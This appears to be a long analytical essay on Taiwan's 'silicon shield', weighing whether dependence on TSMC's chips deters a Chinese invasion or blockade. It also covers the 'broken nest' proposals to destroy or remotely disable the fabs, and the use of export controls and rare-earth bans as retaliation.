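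Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that nobody could control TSMC by force. An invader could not run its factories for long on existing stocks, because some supplies, such as the light-sensitive chemicals used in lithography, keep only for months. TSMC and ASML can also reportedly disable the chipmaking machines remotely, which would stop production sooner.

The argument is persuasive up to a point, but a captured fab could still be of some use to China. TSMC has many EUV machines, which China has never been able to buy. Chinese engineers could learn from the machines even if they could not use them to print another wafer.

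The suppliers' refusal is also a threat that China may doubt. Refusing would be easy after a destructive invasion, because there would be little output left to lose. It would be harder if Taiwan gave in to pressure, the fabs survived, and TSMC's engineers went on making chips for Nvidia under a government that answered to Beijing. The Netherlands, Japan and the United States could then enforce their refusal only by shutting down the source of most of the world's advanced chips, and their own companies would press them hard to find an excuse not to. Existing export controls would make the threat slightly more credible, since the ban on selling EUV machines to China is already in force and a government would have to decide openly to make an exception.

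A larger difficulty is that the fabs are only a secondary prize. Suppose that working fabs account for 10 of the 100 units that success is worth in the invented example, and that Pham and Scholten are right that China would get nothing from them. With a 60% chance of success, the expected gain falls from 60 to 54 and the value of attacking falls from 13 to 7. The attack still goes ahead because its value remains positive.

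China's own statements suggest that 10 may be too high. The Anti-Secession Law of 2005 allows China to use "non-peaceful means" against Taiwan if Taiwan secedes, if something happens that would bring secession about, or if the possibilities for peaceful unification run out. None of these conditions concerns chips. In a 2022 white paper, the Chinese government based its case for unification on history, sovereignty and national rejuvenation. Governments don't always publish their real motives, but China was making this claim decades before TSMC existed, so there is little reason to doubt it. Mark Liu himself told the New York Times in 2023 that China would neither invade because of semiconductors nor hold back because of them.

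### Testing the idea on past crises

Pham and Scholten tested their theory on a wider set of cases in *Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* (2026), published in the *Review of International Political Economy*. A global value chain is a production process in which several countries each add something to the product. They examined whether this kind of trade prevents war better than ordinary trade, in which one country sells another its oil or wheat.

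In an earlier conference version, *Complex Global Value Chains and Economic Interdependence* (2023), the key variable is the internationally sourced inputs of traded goods. Two pairs of countries might trade the same amount in dollars, but one pair might trade coal and the other machines full of parts from elsewhere. On this theory, the second pair should be less likely to fight, because neither country could get the machines by conquering the other.

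The 2026 study uses qualitative comparative analysis to examine all international crises and whether they escalated. Researchers record which of several conditions were present in each case, then look for combinations that regularly go with a particular outcome. For example, they might find that crises between states with both heavy trade and many shared inputs rarely turned violent, while crises with heavy trade alone often did. The method handles combinations of causes well, but it only scores how consistently a combination goes with an outcome and how many cases the combination covers. A policymaker can't use those scores to estimate how much one more chokepoint lowers the risk of war.

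Pham and Scholten conclude that value chains promote peace on the whole, and that bringing production home can unintentionally make war more likely. They illustrate this with the relations between Taiwan, China and the United States over chips.

The result gives the theory some support, but there are several reasons not to rely on it heavily for Taiwan. A study of crises only covers cases where deterrence has partly failed, so if shared production keeps most quarrels from becoming crises, the study will miss the main benefit of shared production. The bias could also run the other way, since countries with a lot to lose may let a quarrel become a crisis only when they care about it enough to fight.

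Complex value chains are also fairly new, and the countries most involved in them tend to be rich, allied with one another, or both, which gives them other reasons not to fight. Counting foreign inputs is also a rough way to find chokepoints. A family car has parts from a dozen countries, but the manufacturer could buy most of those parts elsewhere within a year or two, while an EUV machine depends on a single maker of mirrors. The chip case can't settle the matter either, because Pham and Scholten's theory and most rival theories all predict that China would not have invaded Taiwan so far.

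### When dependence makes war more attractive

In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), the political scientist Dale Copeland argues that dependence on trade restrains leaders only while they expect the trade to continue. If they expect to lose it, the same dependence becomes a reason to fight now, while they still can.

Copeland's best-known example is Japan in 1941, which bought about 80% of its oil from the United States. After Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina that summer, Washington cut off the oil, and Japan's leaders could calculate roughly when their navy would run out of fuel. They attacked in December. More trade with America in the 1930s would have made Japan's position in 1941 worse, because Japan would have had more to lose from the embargo.

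A small change to the formula accounts for part of this. An attacker's self-harm now counts only to the extent that holding back would have prevented it. Suppose Chinese leaders think they have only a 40% chance of keeping access to Taiwan's chips even if they don't attack. They then expect to suffer 12 of the 20 units of harm anyway, so attacking adds only 8. The value of attacking, compared with holding back, rises from 13 to 25.

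Taiwan's chips may give China a reason to seize them as well as a reason to be cautious. In 2022 Chen Wenling, a prominent economist at the China Center for International Economic Exchanges, a government-linked Chinese think tank, said that China must seize TSMC if the West imposed sanctions on China like those on Russia. She was worried that TSMC was moving its capacity to the United States. She was not announcing government policy.

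Pham and Scholten's argument about captured fabs is most useful here. Copeland's theory is most alarming when conquest would restore what the attacker is about to lose, as Japan hoped seizing Indonesian oil would. China could not restore its chip supply by capturing fabs that soon stopped working, so a Chinese leader who understood the supply chain would have no reason to follow Chen's advice. But the argument does not address the simpler problem that a country expecting to lose its chips anyway has less to lose from a war.

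It is hard to know how pessimistic China's leaders are about future access to chips, because American policy has shifted back and forth. Washington has allowed H200 sales and, according to Pham and Scholten, lifted restrictions on chip-design software in July 2025. But a summit between Trump and Xi in May 2026 produced no agreement on technology. Chinese leaders probably expect trouble getting the most advanced AI chips, but they have less reason to expect trouble getting processors for phones and cars. China is therefore in a much better position than Japan was in 1941. Japan's fleet could not have sailed without oil, whereas China's economy grew for years under tight controls on AI chips.

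Pham and Scholten recommend narrow export controls with expiry dates and clear conditions for removal, so that China can expect trade to continue if it behaves. They admit that whether this is good advice depends on when war is likely. A government that expects an attack in the next few years and little danger afterwards might sensibly prefer to slow China down now. Their advice suits a risk spread over decades, and the desire for unification seems likely to last that long.

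### What Russia's invasion showed about trade

Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 even though the European Union was its largest trading partner, accounting for more than a third of its trade in goods. Pham and Scholten argue that this trade did not deter Russia because it sold oil and gas, which it could redirect to other buyers with manageable disruption, and because it wanted land and resources that an army could take.

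Their explanation leaves out Russia's imports. Most of its airliners came from Boeing and Airbus, and its weapons contained many foreign electronics. Researchers at RUSI, a British defence think tank, examined 27 Russian military systems in 2022 and found at least 450 kinds of foreign-made components. Russia could not have obtained replacements by conquering Ukraine, so on Pham and Scholten's theory this dependence should have restrained it. Perhaps Russia's leaders expected a short war and mild sanctions, or expected to smuggle in what they needed, which they largely managed to do. China's leaders could make similar guesses about a war over Taiwan.

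Ukraine had a similar shield in the pipelines that carried Russian gas across its territory to Europe. Ukrainian leaders opposed Nord Stream 2, a pipeline that would have bypassed the country, partly because they believed the transit route discouraged a Russian attack. Russia attacked anyway, and it kept sending gas through Ukraine and paying Ukraine transit fees until the end of 2024.

This is consistent with *Wartime Commercial Policy and Trade between Enemies*, in which the political scientist Mariya Grinberg shows that states often have good reasons to keep trading with an enemy. She argues that these reasons are stronger the more the two economies depend on each other. Theories of entanglement usually assume that war ends trade, but if leaders expect some of it to survive, the prospect of losing trade will restrain them less.

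Grinberg's argument applies better to most of China's trade than to Taiwan's chips. A government can choose to keep gas flowing through a pipeline in wartime, but an invasion would probably stop Taiwan's fabs whatever Taipei and Beijing wanted, because fabs can't run without power and chemicals. China's trade with Europe or South-East Asia might well continue, so estimates that assume a complete break with America's allies may overstate the loss that Chinese leaders expect.

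The world's need for Ukrainian goods did little to protect Ukraine. Reuters estimated in 2022 that two Ukrainian companies made about half of the world's chip-grade neon, a gas used in lithography lasers. Both stopped production when Russia invaded, and chipmakers kept producing by using their stocks and finding other suppliers. Taiwan's chips are far harder to replace, so the world's need for them should protect Taiwan more than the need for neon protected Ukraine. But the invasion suggests that a government that cares about territory may not put trade first.

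### Would the United States fight for chips?

Someone who doubts that trade would restrain China might still think the shield works because the United States would defend its supply of chips. Goldstein opposes going to war over chips, but he takes seriously the possibility that the United States would. In his November 2026 article, he writes that TSMC's American investment could come to look like a large bribe to keep Washington committed to Taiwan, and he notes that Taiwanese officials have been telling the American foreign policy elite that their island is indispensable. His fear that the United States will be drawn in would make little sense if the shield had no effect on American decisions.

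The Stimson Center similarly argues that closer ties in chips and AI could deepen America's interest in Taiwan's security, and it welcomes this. Under a trade agreement of January 2026, Taiwanese companies promised to invest $250 billion in American chip and AI industries, and Taiwan's government promised another $250 billion in credit. In the same month, Taiwan endorsed the Pax Silica Declaration, an American-led agreement on AI supply chains, but it was not among the declaration's 14 signatories as of April. The Stimson Center acknowledges that Trump's pressure to move chipmaking to America has made Taiwanese people trust the United States less.

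Chip factories in Arizona are a doubtful reason to defend Taiwan. They help protect the island mainly as long as they depend on it for packaging, engineers and new technology, which they still do. Roger Liu describes critics in Taiwan who fear that moving too much chip production abroad would remove the reason to defend the island.

America's dependence on Taiwan's chips is partly military. Roger Liu notes that TSMC makes chips for the F-35 fighter and for secure communications networks, and most of the electronics in American weapons come from ordinary commercial suppliers. This gives the Pentagon its own reason to keep Taiwan out of Chinese control. It also means that a long war over Taiwan would stop the supply of chips for the weapons America was using to fight it. China might therefore be more convinced that America has a motive to defend Taiwan, but less convinced that it could keep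 fighting.

If the supply of Taiwan's chips stopped, a country that needs them could fight to restore it, but it could also press Taipei to give China enough to end the crisis. A company with two months of chips left would want production restored within two months, and might care little about who had made the concessions. Many governments would take an interest in a crisis because they need the chips, but they would not necessarily take Taiwan's side. Roger Liu gives a related warning that the concentration of chipmaking in Taiwan can attract coercion as well as protection.

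Countries other than the United States could do little of the fighting. Chatham House judges that only the United States can deter China militarily, and suggests that European governments concentrate on helping Taiwan become a harder target and on explaining to China and countries in the Global South the global costs of a conflict. China's leaders surely know most of these costs already, so explaining them seems more worthwhile with governments that have good relations with Beijing and might otherwise treat a crisis as none of their business.

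### Does the shield work against a blockade?

In a blockade, China would not need to run a captured fab. Taiwanese engineers would still run the fabs, foreign companies would still be willing to supply them, and China would control only what entered and left Taiwan. The strongest part of Pham and Scholten's argument therefore does not apply to a blockade.

China could also choose whom to hurt. Chips are small and valuable and usually travel by air, so if China controlled the traffic, it could release some shipments and hold others. It might let through processors for its own phone makers and offer the same treatment to any country that stayed out of the dispute. The world's need for Taiwan's chips would then give China leverage over the countries that were supposed to come to Taiwan's aid. Taiwan could refuse to ship anything on those terms, but it would lose income and goodwill when it badly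 needed both.

Pham and Scholten accept that value chains are best at deterring a full invasion, but they think the chains could also help against blockades and other pressure short of war. A stoppage in Taiwan would hurt every other country in the network and give them all a reason to act against China. They add that for this to work, governments must make clear which Chinese actions they would retaliate against and which reversals they would reward. Taiwan's protection would then come from a threat of punishment, which works only if China believes that a dozen governments would carry it out together.

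A blockade would hurt China's economy. Rhodium Group, a research firm, expects that it would severely disrupt almost all of Taiwan's trade, which came to $922 billion in 2021, and make banks less willing to finance trade with China. Banks can react within days, so China could be hurt well before any factory ran out of chips. But the banks would be responding to the danger of war, and they might do the same if Taiwan made no chips.

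*Lights Out?*, a July 2025 CSIS report on 26 war games about a blockade of Taiwan, found that any blockade created pressure to escalate that was hard to contain and could lead to a large war. It advised the United States to prepare to run supplies through a blockade, so that China would not see one as an easy option, and to have face-saving compromises ready. The games suggest that a blockade is much riskier for China than it looks, mainly because it could lead to a fight with the American navy.

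The war games provide little evidence about whether Taiwan's chips would bring the US Navy to its aid, because in most of them the designers fixed in advance how far each side would escalate, including whether the United States would intervene. They are better evidence of what would happen to Taiwan while it waited for help. Energy was its weakest point. Without new deliveries, natural gas would run out in about ten days, coal in about seven weeks and oil in about twenty weeks. Taiwan closed its last nuclear reactor in May 2025, which left it more dependent on imported fuel.

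In July 2026, Pat Gelsinger, a former chief executive of Intel, warned that a disruption to Taiwan's energy supply could devastate the world economy, and Taiwan's Ministry of Economic Affairs rejected his concerns and defended the resilience of the chip supply chain, according to Focus Taiwan's *MOEA says Taiwan supply chain resilient amid Gelsinger warning* (2026). Neither is neutral, since Gelsinger spent years trying to win customers from TSMC and the ministry has a strong interest in reassuring those customers.

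Recent events support the ministry's view. The war in Iran cut off gas from Qatar, one of Taiwan's largest suppliers, and TSMC still dominated contract chipmaking in the second quarter of 2026, so Taiwan could evidently cope with losing a major supplier. But ships from other countries could still reach its ports then, and a blockade would stop those as well. Gelsinger therefore has the better case on a blockade, which is the danger that matters most here.

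Taiwan could make its fuel last longer by rationing electricity. TSMC used roughly 8% of the island's electricity in 2023, so the government could in principle keep the fabs running for some time by cutting off other users. But few governments could leave people without power for long to keep factories making chips for export, and there might be no ships or aircraft to carry the chips or imported chemicals to make more.

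Larger gas reserves would therefore strengthen the silicon shield against a blockade. Taiwan requires importers to hold 11 days' supply, rising to 14 in 2027, but even that would run out before manufacturers' stocks of chips did. If Taiwan could hold out for six months, Chinese factories would run short of chips while the blockade's outcome was still undecided.

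## Would a threat to destroy Taiwan's fabs deter an invasion?

If the silicon shield works, it works because other countries want Taiwan's fabs to keep running. *Broken Nest* (McKinney and Harris, 2021) proposed that Taiwan instead threaten to destroy the fabs if China invaded. The title comes from a Chinese proverb that no egg stays whole beneath a broken nest. "Broken nest" has since become a general name for plans to deter an invasion by threatening to destroy or disable Taiwan's fabs.

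### The 2021 proposal

McKinney and Harris thought China could probably overrun Taiwan even if the United States intervened. A Chinese analyst with connections in the navy had told them that China's armed forces aimed to complete an invasion in 14 hours and expected the United States and Japan to need 24 hours to respond. If American forces could not stop an invasion, Washington could only threaten a wider war against a nuclear-armed country, and China would have good reason to doubt that threat. McKinney and Harris therefore wanted a punishment that did not require Americans to fight.

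One analyst's remark is weak evidence for such a pessimistic view. Roger Cliff (2022), a specialist on China's armed forces at the US Army War College, disagreed with it in a podcast about the article, also called *Broken Nest*. He thinks the United States can keep the ability to defeat an invasion without an all-out arms race. McKinney later stressed how hard an invasion would be. In ChinaTalk's *Deterring a Taiwan Invasion*, a 2024 interview, he cited the 1944 American plans to take Taiwan from Japan, which called for three attackers to each defender. Taiwan now has 169,000 active soldiers, so by that ratio China would need about half a million troops on the island, and he doubted it could land them fast enough. If he is right, Taiwan needs the broken nest strategy less than the 2021 article suggested.

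The central threat was to destroy TSMC's facilities. McKinney and Harris cited an estimate that China made only 6% of the chips it used in 2020, though their later work puts the figure at 16%. They argued that without Taiwan's chips, China's high-tech industries would stop in the middle of a war and suffer for years afterwards. The Communist Party would also break its promises to the public to build a modern economy by 2035 and a great modern country by 2049.

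*Broken Nest* acknowledges that China might not believe Taiwan would destroy its own fabs. It suggests an automatic mechanism that would destroy them once an invasion was confirmed, and public promises from Taiwan's leaders never to let the industry fall into an enemy's hands. Under this plan, the United States and its allies would offer refuge to Taiwan's chip engineers and plan their evacuation. McKinney explained in an interview about the paper that factories can eventually be rebuilt, but only with the people who know how to run them.

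Proponents of such a threat cite Sweden, which threatened to destroy its iron mines if Germany invaded during the Second World War. Germany never invaded, but Sweden also sold it millions of tonnes of ore a year for most of the war. German leaders could get the ore by leaving Sweden alone and risked losing it by attacking. Taiwan can offer China the same choice with processors for phones and cars, but only to a much lesser extent with the AI chips that American export controls restrict.

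McKinney and Harris did not expect the threat to the fabs to deter an invasion alone, so they proposed other measures as well. Taiwan would buy weapons suited to stopping a landing, such as sea mines and truck-mounted anti-ship missiles, and prepare its people for a long resistance to occupation. It would also aim missiles at China's chip factories, including SMIC's in Shanghai. The United States would organise a ban on chip exports to China, and Japan, South Korea and Australia would threaten to build up their forces, perhaps even with nuclear weapons.

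In return for China's restraint, Washington would restate that it considers Taiwan's status undetermined and has no plans to support independence. It might also reduce its forces near China once the other punishments were in place. Mao Zedong told Henry Kissinger in 1975 that he would not take Taiwan even as a gift, because it was full of counter-revolutionaries and "not wantable". The plan was meant to make Taiwan unwantable again, while leaving China some hope of peaceful unification.

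Cliff objected that these promises were already American policy. But they can reassure China only if it believes them, and the authors argue that it increasingly does not. By 2024 they had counted 27 "firsts" in American dealings with Taiwan, such as a meeting between John Bolton, then the US national security adviser, and his Taiwanese counterpart. Making fewer such gestures might reassure Beijing more than restating the policy.

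### How much would the threat add?

Eric Chan, a strategist at the US Air Force's headquarters, challenged McKinney and Harris in an earlier episode of the podcast (McKinney, Harris and Chan, 2022, *Broken Nest*). He argued that Xi Jinping cares less about the economy than earlier Chinese leaders did. Xi had accepted heavy losses to crack down on Hong Kong, technology companies and private tutoring, and Chan expected him to accept more for Taiwan. In a war, Chan said, the party would worry about food and fuel long before it worried about chips.

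Harris replied that American intelligence officials had reportedly found Xi concerned about access to Taiwan's chips. McKinney added that China accounted for a third of the world's demand for chips, while Chinese suppliers met only a tenth of that demand. These replies show that losing the chips would hurt China, but Chan's examples suggest that Xi might accept the loss anyway. Hong Kong is an imperfect comparison, though, because the crackdown there never threatened to stop factories across China.

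Cliff sided with Chan on the economics. He noted that China exports more than $600 billion of goods a year to the United States and Japan alone, and would probably lose that trade in a war over Taiwan. He thought the cost of losing the chips would be minor by comparison. But McKinsey's estimate that losing Taiwan's chips would cut China's GDP by 16% suggests that the cost would be substantial.

Even if the loss is large, an invasion would probably inflict most of it on China with or without a demolition plan. Chan pointed out that TSMC's headquarters and some of its fabs are about seven miles from a likely landing area. TSMC has other large fabs further south that might escape shelling, but they would still need electricity and imported chemicals. Harris answered that China should face the guaranteed destruction of the fabs rather than a risk of accidental damage.

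The invented example, in which China's self-harm is 20 and an attack is worth 13, can illustrate the difference. Suppose all the self-harm comes from lost chips, and an invasion has an 80% chance of wrecking the fabs even if nobody plans to destroy them. Certain loss of the fabs would then harm China by 25. If Chinese leaders were sure a demolition plan would work, it would add 5 to China's expected losses and reduce the value of attacking to 8. If they thought it had only a 50% chance of working, it would add 2.5.

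The plan would add much more if China expected to take the fabs intact, perhaps after a sudden collapse of Taiwan's government. If the chance of accidental damage were only 20%, certain demolition would add 20. But a government that surrendered within days to spare its people would be unlikely to blow up their largest industry.

Cliff also doubted that outsiders could calculate how much harm would deter China. Travel, trade and investment across the strait already give China most of the material benefits of unification, so the remaining value is almost entirely symbolic. He thought China's leaders would accept almost any harm if they believed they were about to lose Taiwan for good. This is a problem for any threat of punishment, which is why Cliff preferred denial. Chan's answer was to threaten enough military destruction to endanger the party's hold on power, which Cliff considered hugely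 escalatory.

### The cost to Taiwan and its friends

Once an invasion had begun, Taiwan's leaders would have little reason to carry out the threat. They would be destroying what their soldiers were fighting to protect or, if the defence was failing, taking away jobs survivors would need. An automatic mechanism would remove the choice, but Chinese forces often exercise around the island, and a false alarm could cause a world recession. Taiwan could keep a way to cancel the demolition, but China would then wonder whether Taiwan would cancel it.

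Taiwan's officials have rejected the idea of destroying the fabs. *Deterrence Gap* (McKinney and Harris, 2024), a monograph for the US Army War College, reports that Chen Ming-tong, then head of Taiwan's intelligence service, told legislators in 2022 that there were no plans to disable them. He said that even if China got the "golden hen", it would not be able to lay golden eggs. In 2023 the defence minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng, said Taiwan would not let the United States destroy the industry either. These statements don't rule out a secret plan, but a secret plan would do little to deter an invasion.

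Chan wrote in the Global Taiwan Institute's *TSMC* that the threat would be unpopular with the Taiwanese public, and he warned in the debate that any leader who supported it would suffer politically. McKinney and Harris had anticipated part of this objection, arguing that destroying the fabs, even together with a guerrilla war, would hurt Taiwan far less than a war between the United States and China fought around the island. They may be right, but a Taiwanese politician who supported the threat would still have to win an election while promising to destroy the country's most valuable company if China invaded.

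The strategy might also damage morale, because the government would be asking people to fight while it planned for defeat and the best-paid engineers left on the first flights. McKinney and Harris admitted that Taiwanese people might be less willing to fight if they thought American help was not coming. They also thought Taiwan might need a shock, given its low defence spending, but the shock could just as easily persuade people to seek terms with Beijing.

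The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* raises a more practical objection, that Taiwan's forces would need TSMC's chips for their missiles. This matters only in a long war, because an advanced chip takes roughly three months to make and must then be built into a weapon. Taiwan would fight the first weeks with its existing stocks.

Destroying the fabs would also harm Taiwan's friends. Bloomberg estimates that in a war, South Korea and Japan would each lose a larger share of their output than China would. Those estimates cover more than chips, but they cast doubt on McKinney's claim, made in his interview, that the costs would fall mainly on China. The strategy needs both countries to join in punishing China, and they might object to a plan that would wreck their own electronics industries.

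A demolition plan could even give other countries less reason to help Taiwan. Harris described the chip industry as a commitment device that keeps the "free world" involved, and proposed using it to keep China out instead. These two uses conflict if Taiwan destroys the fabs as soon as an invasion begins, because other countries would no longer have a chip supply to save. In the invented example, if the chance of retaliation fell from 0.5 to 0.4, China's expected punishment would fall by 5.4 units, more than the 5 units that a fully believed demolition plan had added.

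Taiwan could avoid this by waiting to destroy the fabs until China was about to capture them. Its friends would then have an urgent reason to intervene while the fabs could still be saved. But waiting would also give China a chance to seize the fabs first, and a Chinese government that took the threat seriously would try harder to surprise Taiwan. It might also be tempted to attack before the demolition plan was ready. That temptation is probably weak, because China wants Taiwan much more than it wants the fabs and would be unlikely to time a war to save them.

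### Denying a prize or inflicting a punishment

Destroying the fabs could make an invasion less attractive in two ways. China would gain less from victory if it could not use the fabs, and it would suffer more from the war if it could no longer buy their chips. In the 2022 debate, Harris insisted that he and McKinney had argued only that China would suffer from losing the chips. Many commentators had understood them to say that China wanted Taiwan for its chip industry. Tom's Hardware's *Trump nominee favors ‘destroying TSMC’ fabs if China invades Taiwan* still described their article this way in 2024.

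China's government made a similar objection, dismissing the strategy because semiconductors are not why it seeks unification. McKinney and Harris replied that they had never tried to explain why China wants Taiwan, only to change how much it would lose by invading at a given time. This is a fair reply, since a threat can increase those losses whatever China's reason for wanting Taiwan.

*Deterrence Gap*, a 2024 paper by the same authors, however, gave more weight to the fabs as a prize. It argued that American export controls would soon leave China with nothing to lose from the fabs' destruction, which weakened the threat. It also argued that the controls had turned the silicon shield into a "Silicon Magnet", because a country that could neither make nor buy advanced chips might decide to take them. The paper quoted the Chinese commentator Chen Feng, who called Taiwan's chip industry a springboard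 for transforming China's economy. To remove the temptation, it argued, Taiwan had to show that it could and would destroy the fabs if China tried to take them.

The claim that China will soon have nothing to lose is too strong, because many of its phones, cars and machines still use Taiwanese chips. Chen Feng's view is also weak evidence of what the Chinese government wants. But the export controls did shift the balance between the two arguments. The less China can buy from the fabs in peacetime, the more the case for destroying them depends on what China could do with them after a conquest.

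As Pham and Scholten argued, a captured fab would soon stop without foreign supplies. But McKinney and Harris consider it naive to assume that China could never get one running. They note that about a tenth of Taiwan's specialist chip workers had already moved to China, and say China could bribe or coerce many of the others. They also doubt that foreign suppliers would keep refusing to supply captured fabs.

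If a captured fab could not run, destroying it would deny China nothing and add little punishment, because China would lose the chips either way. The main difference would be how long the loss lasted. An idle fab could restart if the Netherlands, Japan and the United States made a deal with Beijing, but a destroyed one would take years to rebuild. The remaining argument for destruction is therefore that it protects against these suppliers giving in. But it would also prevent Taiwan's friends from offering to restart the fabs in exchange for a Chinese withdrawal.

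China might also make the threat itself. McKinney and Harris describe a future in which China can make enough older-generation chips for its own needs while the United States still depends on Taiwan. China could then threaten to destroy TSMC unless Washington accepted a political settlement.

### Taiwan, Washington or the machine makers

The United States, rather than Taiwan, might be the one to disable TSMC's fabs. In February 2024 Elbridge Colby, a former Pentagon official, wrote on X that "Disabling or destroying TSMC is table stakes if China is taking over Taiwan", meaning it was the least the United States should do. According to Tom's Hardware, he also thought the job should not be left to Taiwan's government or armed forces. Donald Trump nominated him that December as under secretary of defence for policy.

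An American threat to destroy the fabs avoids one weakness of a Taiwanese threat, because American leaders would not be destroying their own country's livelihood. But they would be cutting off nearly all of their own companies' supply of AI chips, so China could still doubt them. The threat should become more believable as TSMC's plants in Arizona grow, though Taiwan may then fear that the United States is preparing to manage without it.

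Colby's version also loses the main attraction of the original proposal, which McKinney and Harris designed so that the United States would take no action that China would regard as an act of war. They warned that if China did regard the United States as a belligerent, it might strike American forces first. An American attack on the fabs would hit territory that China claims as its own, against the stated wishes of the people the United States was supposed to be helping. As with demolition by Taiwan, the damage would take years to undo.

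Disabling the chipmaking machines remotely would be less drastic than destroying the fabs. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people, that ASML and TSMC had ways to disable the most advanced machines if China invaded. According to TechCentral's (2024) version of the story, American officials had privately raised the danger of an invasion with the Dutch and Taiwanese governments, and ASML had assured Dutch officials that it could disable the machines remotely. The Bangkok Post's *Taiwanese chip giant has invasion defence ready* added that this ability comes with the regular servicing and updates the machines need. Many outlets repeated the story, but all relied on Bloomberg's report. ASML declined to comment when TNW (2024) asked about it.

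It is unclear who would decide whether to shut down ASML's machines in Taiwan remotely. ASML might act alone, wait for an order from the Dutch government or leave the choice to TSMC. The Dutch government would find it easier to approve a shutdown than Taiwan would to blow up its own factories, since a shutdown would kill nobody and leave the buildings intact. ASML would have more reason to hesitate because of its large sales to China. Nobody has publicly promised to shut the machines down, so China must guess whether anyone would.

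Whoever ordered a remote shutdown could presumably reverse it. That makes a shutdown much safer than explosives if someone misreads a military exercise as an invasion, and it leaves the option of offering China a restart in exchange for withdrawing. But it also lets China hope that pressure on ASML or the Dutch government would eventually get the machines running again. A remote shutdown is probably the most believable way to deny China the fabs, but as a punishment it adds little to the stoppage that an invasion would cause anyway.

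Chan would use TSMC against smaller provocations instead. If China kept sending fishing boats and dredgers to harass Taiwan's outlying islands, Taiwan could quietly delay TSMC's expansion in Nanjing or some of its chip shipments to China. Taiwan could do this without wrecking its economy and end the delays when the harassment stopped. Chan did not claim that these delays would deter an invasion.

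Before taking office in 2025, Colby urged Taiwan to focus on a "denial defense" against invasion, according to Foreign Affairs' *How War in Taiwan Ends* (2025). Recent spending fits that advice better than it fits a plan to destroy the fabs. The US Army War College's news page describes an $11 billion American arms package for Taiwan that includes equipment for this kind of defence. It also reports that Taiwan's legislature passed a reduced version of a major defence budget in 2026, after blocking it for six months.

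McKinney and Harris now describe "scorched tech", their newer name for destroying the chip industry, as a stopgap until Taiwan has better deterrents. They expect new American bombers and submarines to restore some of the force of American threats by about 2030, and they want Taiwan to build a reserve army that could keep fighting after Chinese troops land. Threatening to destroy the fabs could in principle take less time than building submarines, but Taiwan would first have to agree to destroy its own fabs and then convince China that it meant it. By then, many of the better deterrents, such as mines and missiles, could already be in place.

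## Can economic retaliation deter attacks on the chain?

Economic retaliation is a milder threat than the broken nest strategy, in which Taiwan would ruin its own factories. A government that controls a chokepoint can threaten to stop selling to an attacker, and can lift a ban the next day if the attacker backs down. The United States has cut off supplies of AI chips to China, and China has done the same with rare-earth metals to the United States. Their dispute gives some idea of what such threats can prevent.

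### How a chokepoint becomes a threat

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains where this power comes from. Many global networks grow unevenly because newcomers join the hub that everyone else already uses. Banks, for example, send most of their international payment instructions through SWIFT, a messaging service based in Belgium. A state with power over a hub can monitor what passes through it or shut others out. In 2012 the European Union, under American pressure, ordered SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks. Iran then had trouble making and receiving payments almost everywhere, even in countries that had no dispute with it.

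According to Farrell and Newman, a state can use a hub for coercion only if it has effective jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions suited to using it. A country may host an essential factory and still have no law that lets its government choose the factory's customers.

Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, quotes the claim that states can use networks to "deter unwanted actions" as well as to force changes of policy. The best-known cases, including Iran's, were attempts to force changes. Schelling thought it was harder to make a state undo something than to keep it from starting, because undoing it means backing down in public. The same threats could therefore still work as deterrents even if they have a poor record of forcing changes.

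Retaliation can also come from a different part of the supply chain. Beaumier and Cartwright (2024), in *Cross-Network Weaponization in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, examine how the United States cut off Huawei despite accounting for only 13% of world trade in finished chips. Its first attempt, in 2019, failed because Huawei could still buy from fabs in Taiwan and South Korea. In 2020 Washington extended the ban to chips made anywhere with American software or tools. TSMC could not make advanced chips without those, so it dropped Huawei, whose chairman put the cost at $30 billion a year. Similarly, a country with little to withhold from an attacker could get help from an ally that controls something the attacker's suppliers need.

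Aggarwal and Reddie (2025) warn in *New economic statecraft and global technology conflicts* that rules which apply beyond a state's borders can put foreign companies off its market. A chipmaker that fears another American ban has a reason to buy its tools from other countries.

### What gives the threat its force

The harm from a cut-off depends mostly on how long the target needs to replace the supply. If the target loses *h* a month, has stocks for *K* months and needs *T* months to find a substitute, then roughly

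*H* = *h* × (*T* − *K*).

With a loss of 5 a month, 6 months of stocks and 18 months to find a substitute, *H* is 60, the figure for retaliation in the invented example. If the attacker doubles its stocks and cuts the replacement time to 15 months, *H* falls to 15, and the value of attacking rises from 13 to about 33. The attacker can make both changes before it attacks, and an early threat of retaliation gives it more time to do so.

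Market share is a poor guide to *T*. When Japan restricted chipmaking materials for South Korea in 2019, it reportedly made about 70% of the world's hydrogen fluoride for chips and 90% of two other chemicals. But Beaumier and Cartwright show that Japan imported 99% of its hydrogen fluoride from China and then purified it. So South Korea had to replace only the purification step, and some Japanese suppliers helped by moving production out of Japan to keep their customers. By 2021, South Korea's chip exports were almost back to their 2018 peak.

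Those suppliers' behaviour illustrates a general weakness of such threats, which depend on companies to carry them out. In Park's model, a ban works only if the government also blocks every other firm that could enter the market, which may mean paying foreign governments to give up the business. When more countries share in production, more of them have to cooperate.

Chen and Evers (2023), in *Wars without Gun Smoke*, find that high-value businesses in the dominant power tend to resist its use of economic weapons because they lose sales, while low-value businesses in the rising power tend to cooperate because they benefit. This fits the American and Chinese cases well. Nvidia made about $17 billion from China in its 2025 financial year and lobbied hard to keep selling there. China earns only a few billion dollars a year from rare earths and the magnets made from them, so it can withhold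 them at little cost. Nvidia's resistance may now weaken, since its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November 2026. The Business Times' *AI chips, rare earths and trade* (2026) describes him as perhaps the strongest advocate in Washington of selling AI hardware to China.

### Chips against rare earths

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals. China mines most of the world's supply and refines more than 90% of it, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Their strategic value comes mostly from strong magnets for cars, missiles and machinery, but chipmakers also need small amounts of some, such as yttrium for coatings inside etching machines.

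In December 2024, a day after Washington tightened its controls on chipmaking tools and high-bandwidth memory, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. On 4 April 2025, two days after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, including yttrium. Ford closed a factory in Chicago for a week in May because it ran out of magnets. Washington responded by restricting sales of chip-design software and jet-engine parts to China, then lifted the restrictions over the summer in return for faster Chinese licences.

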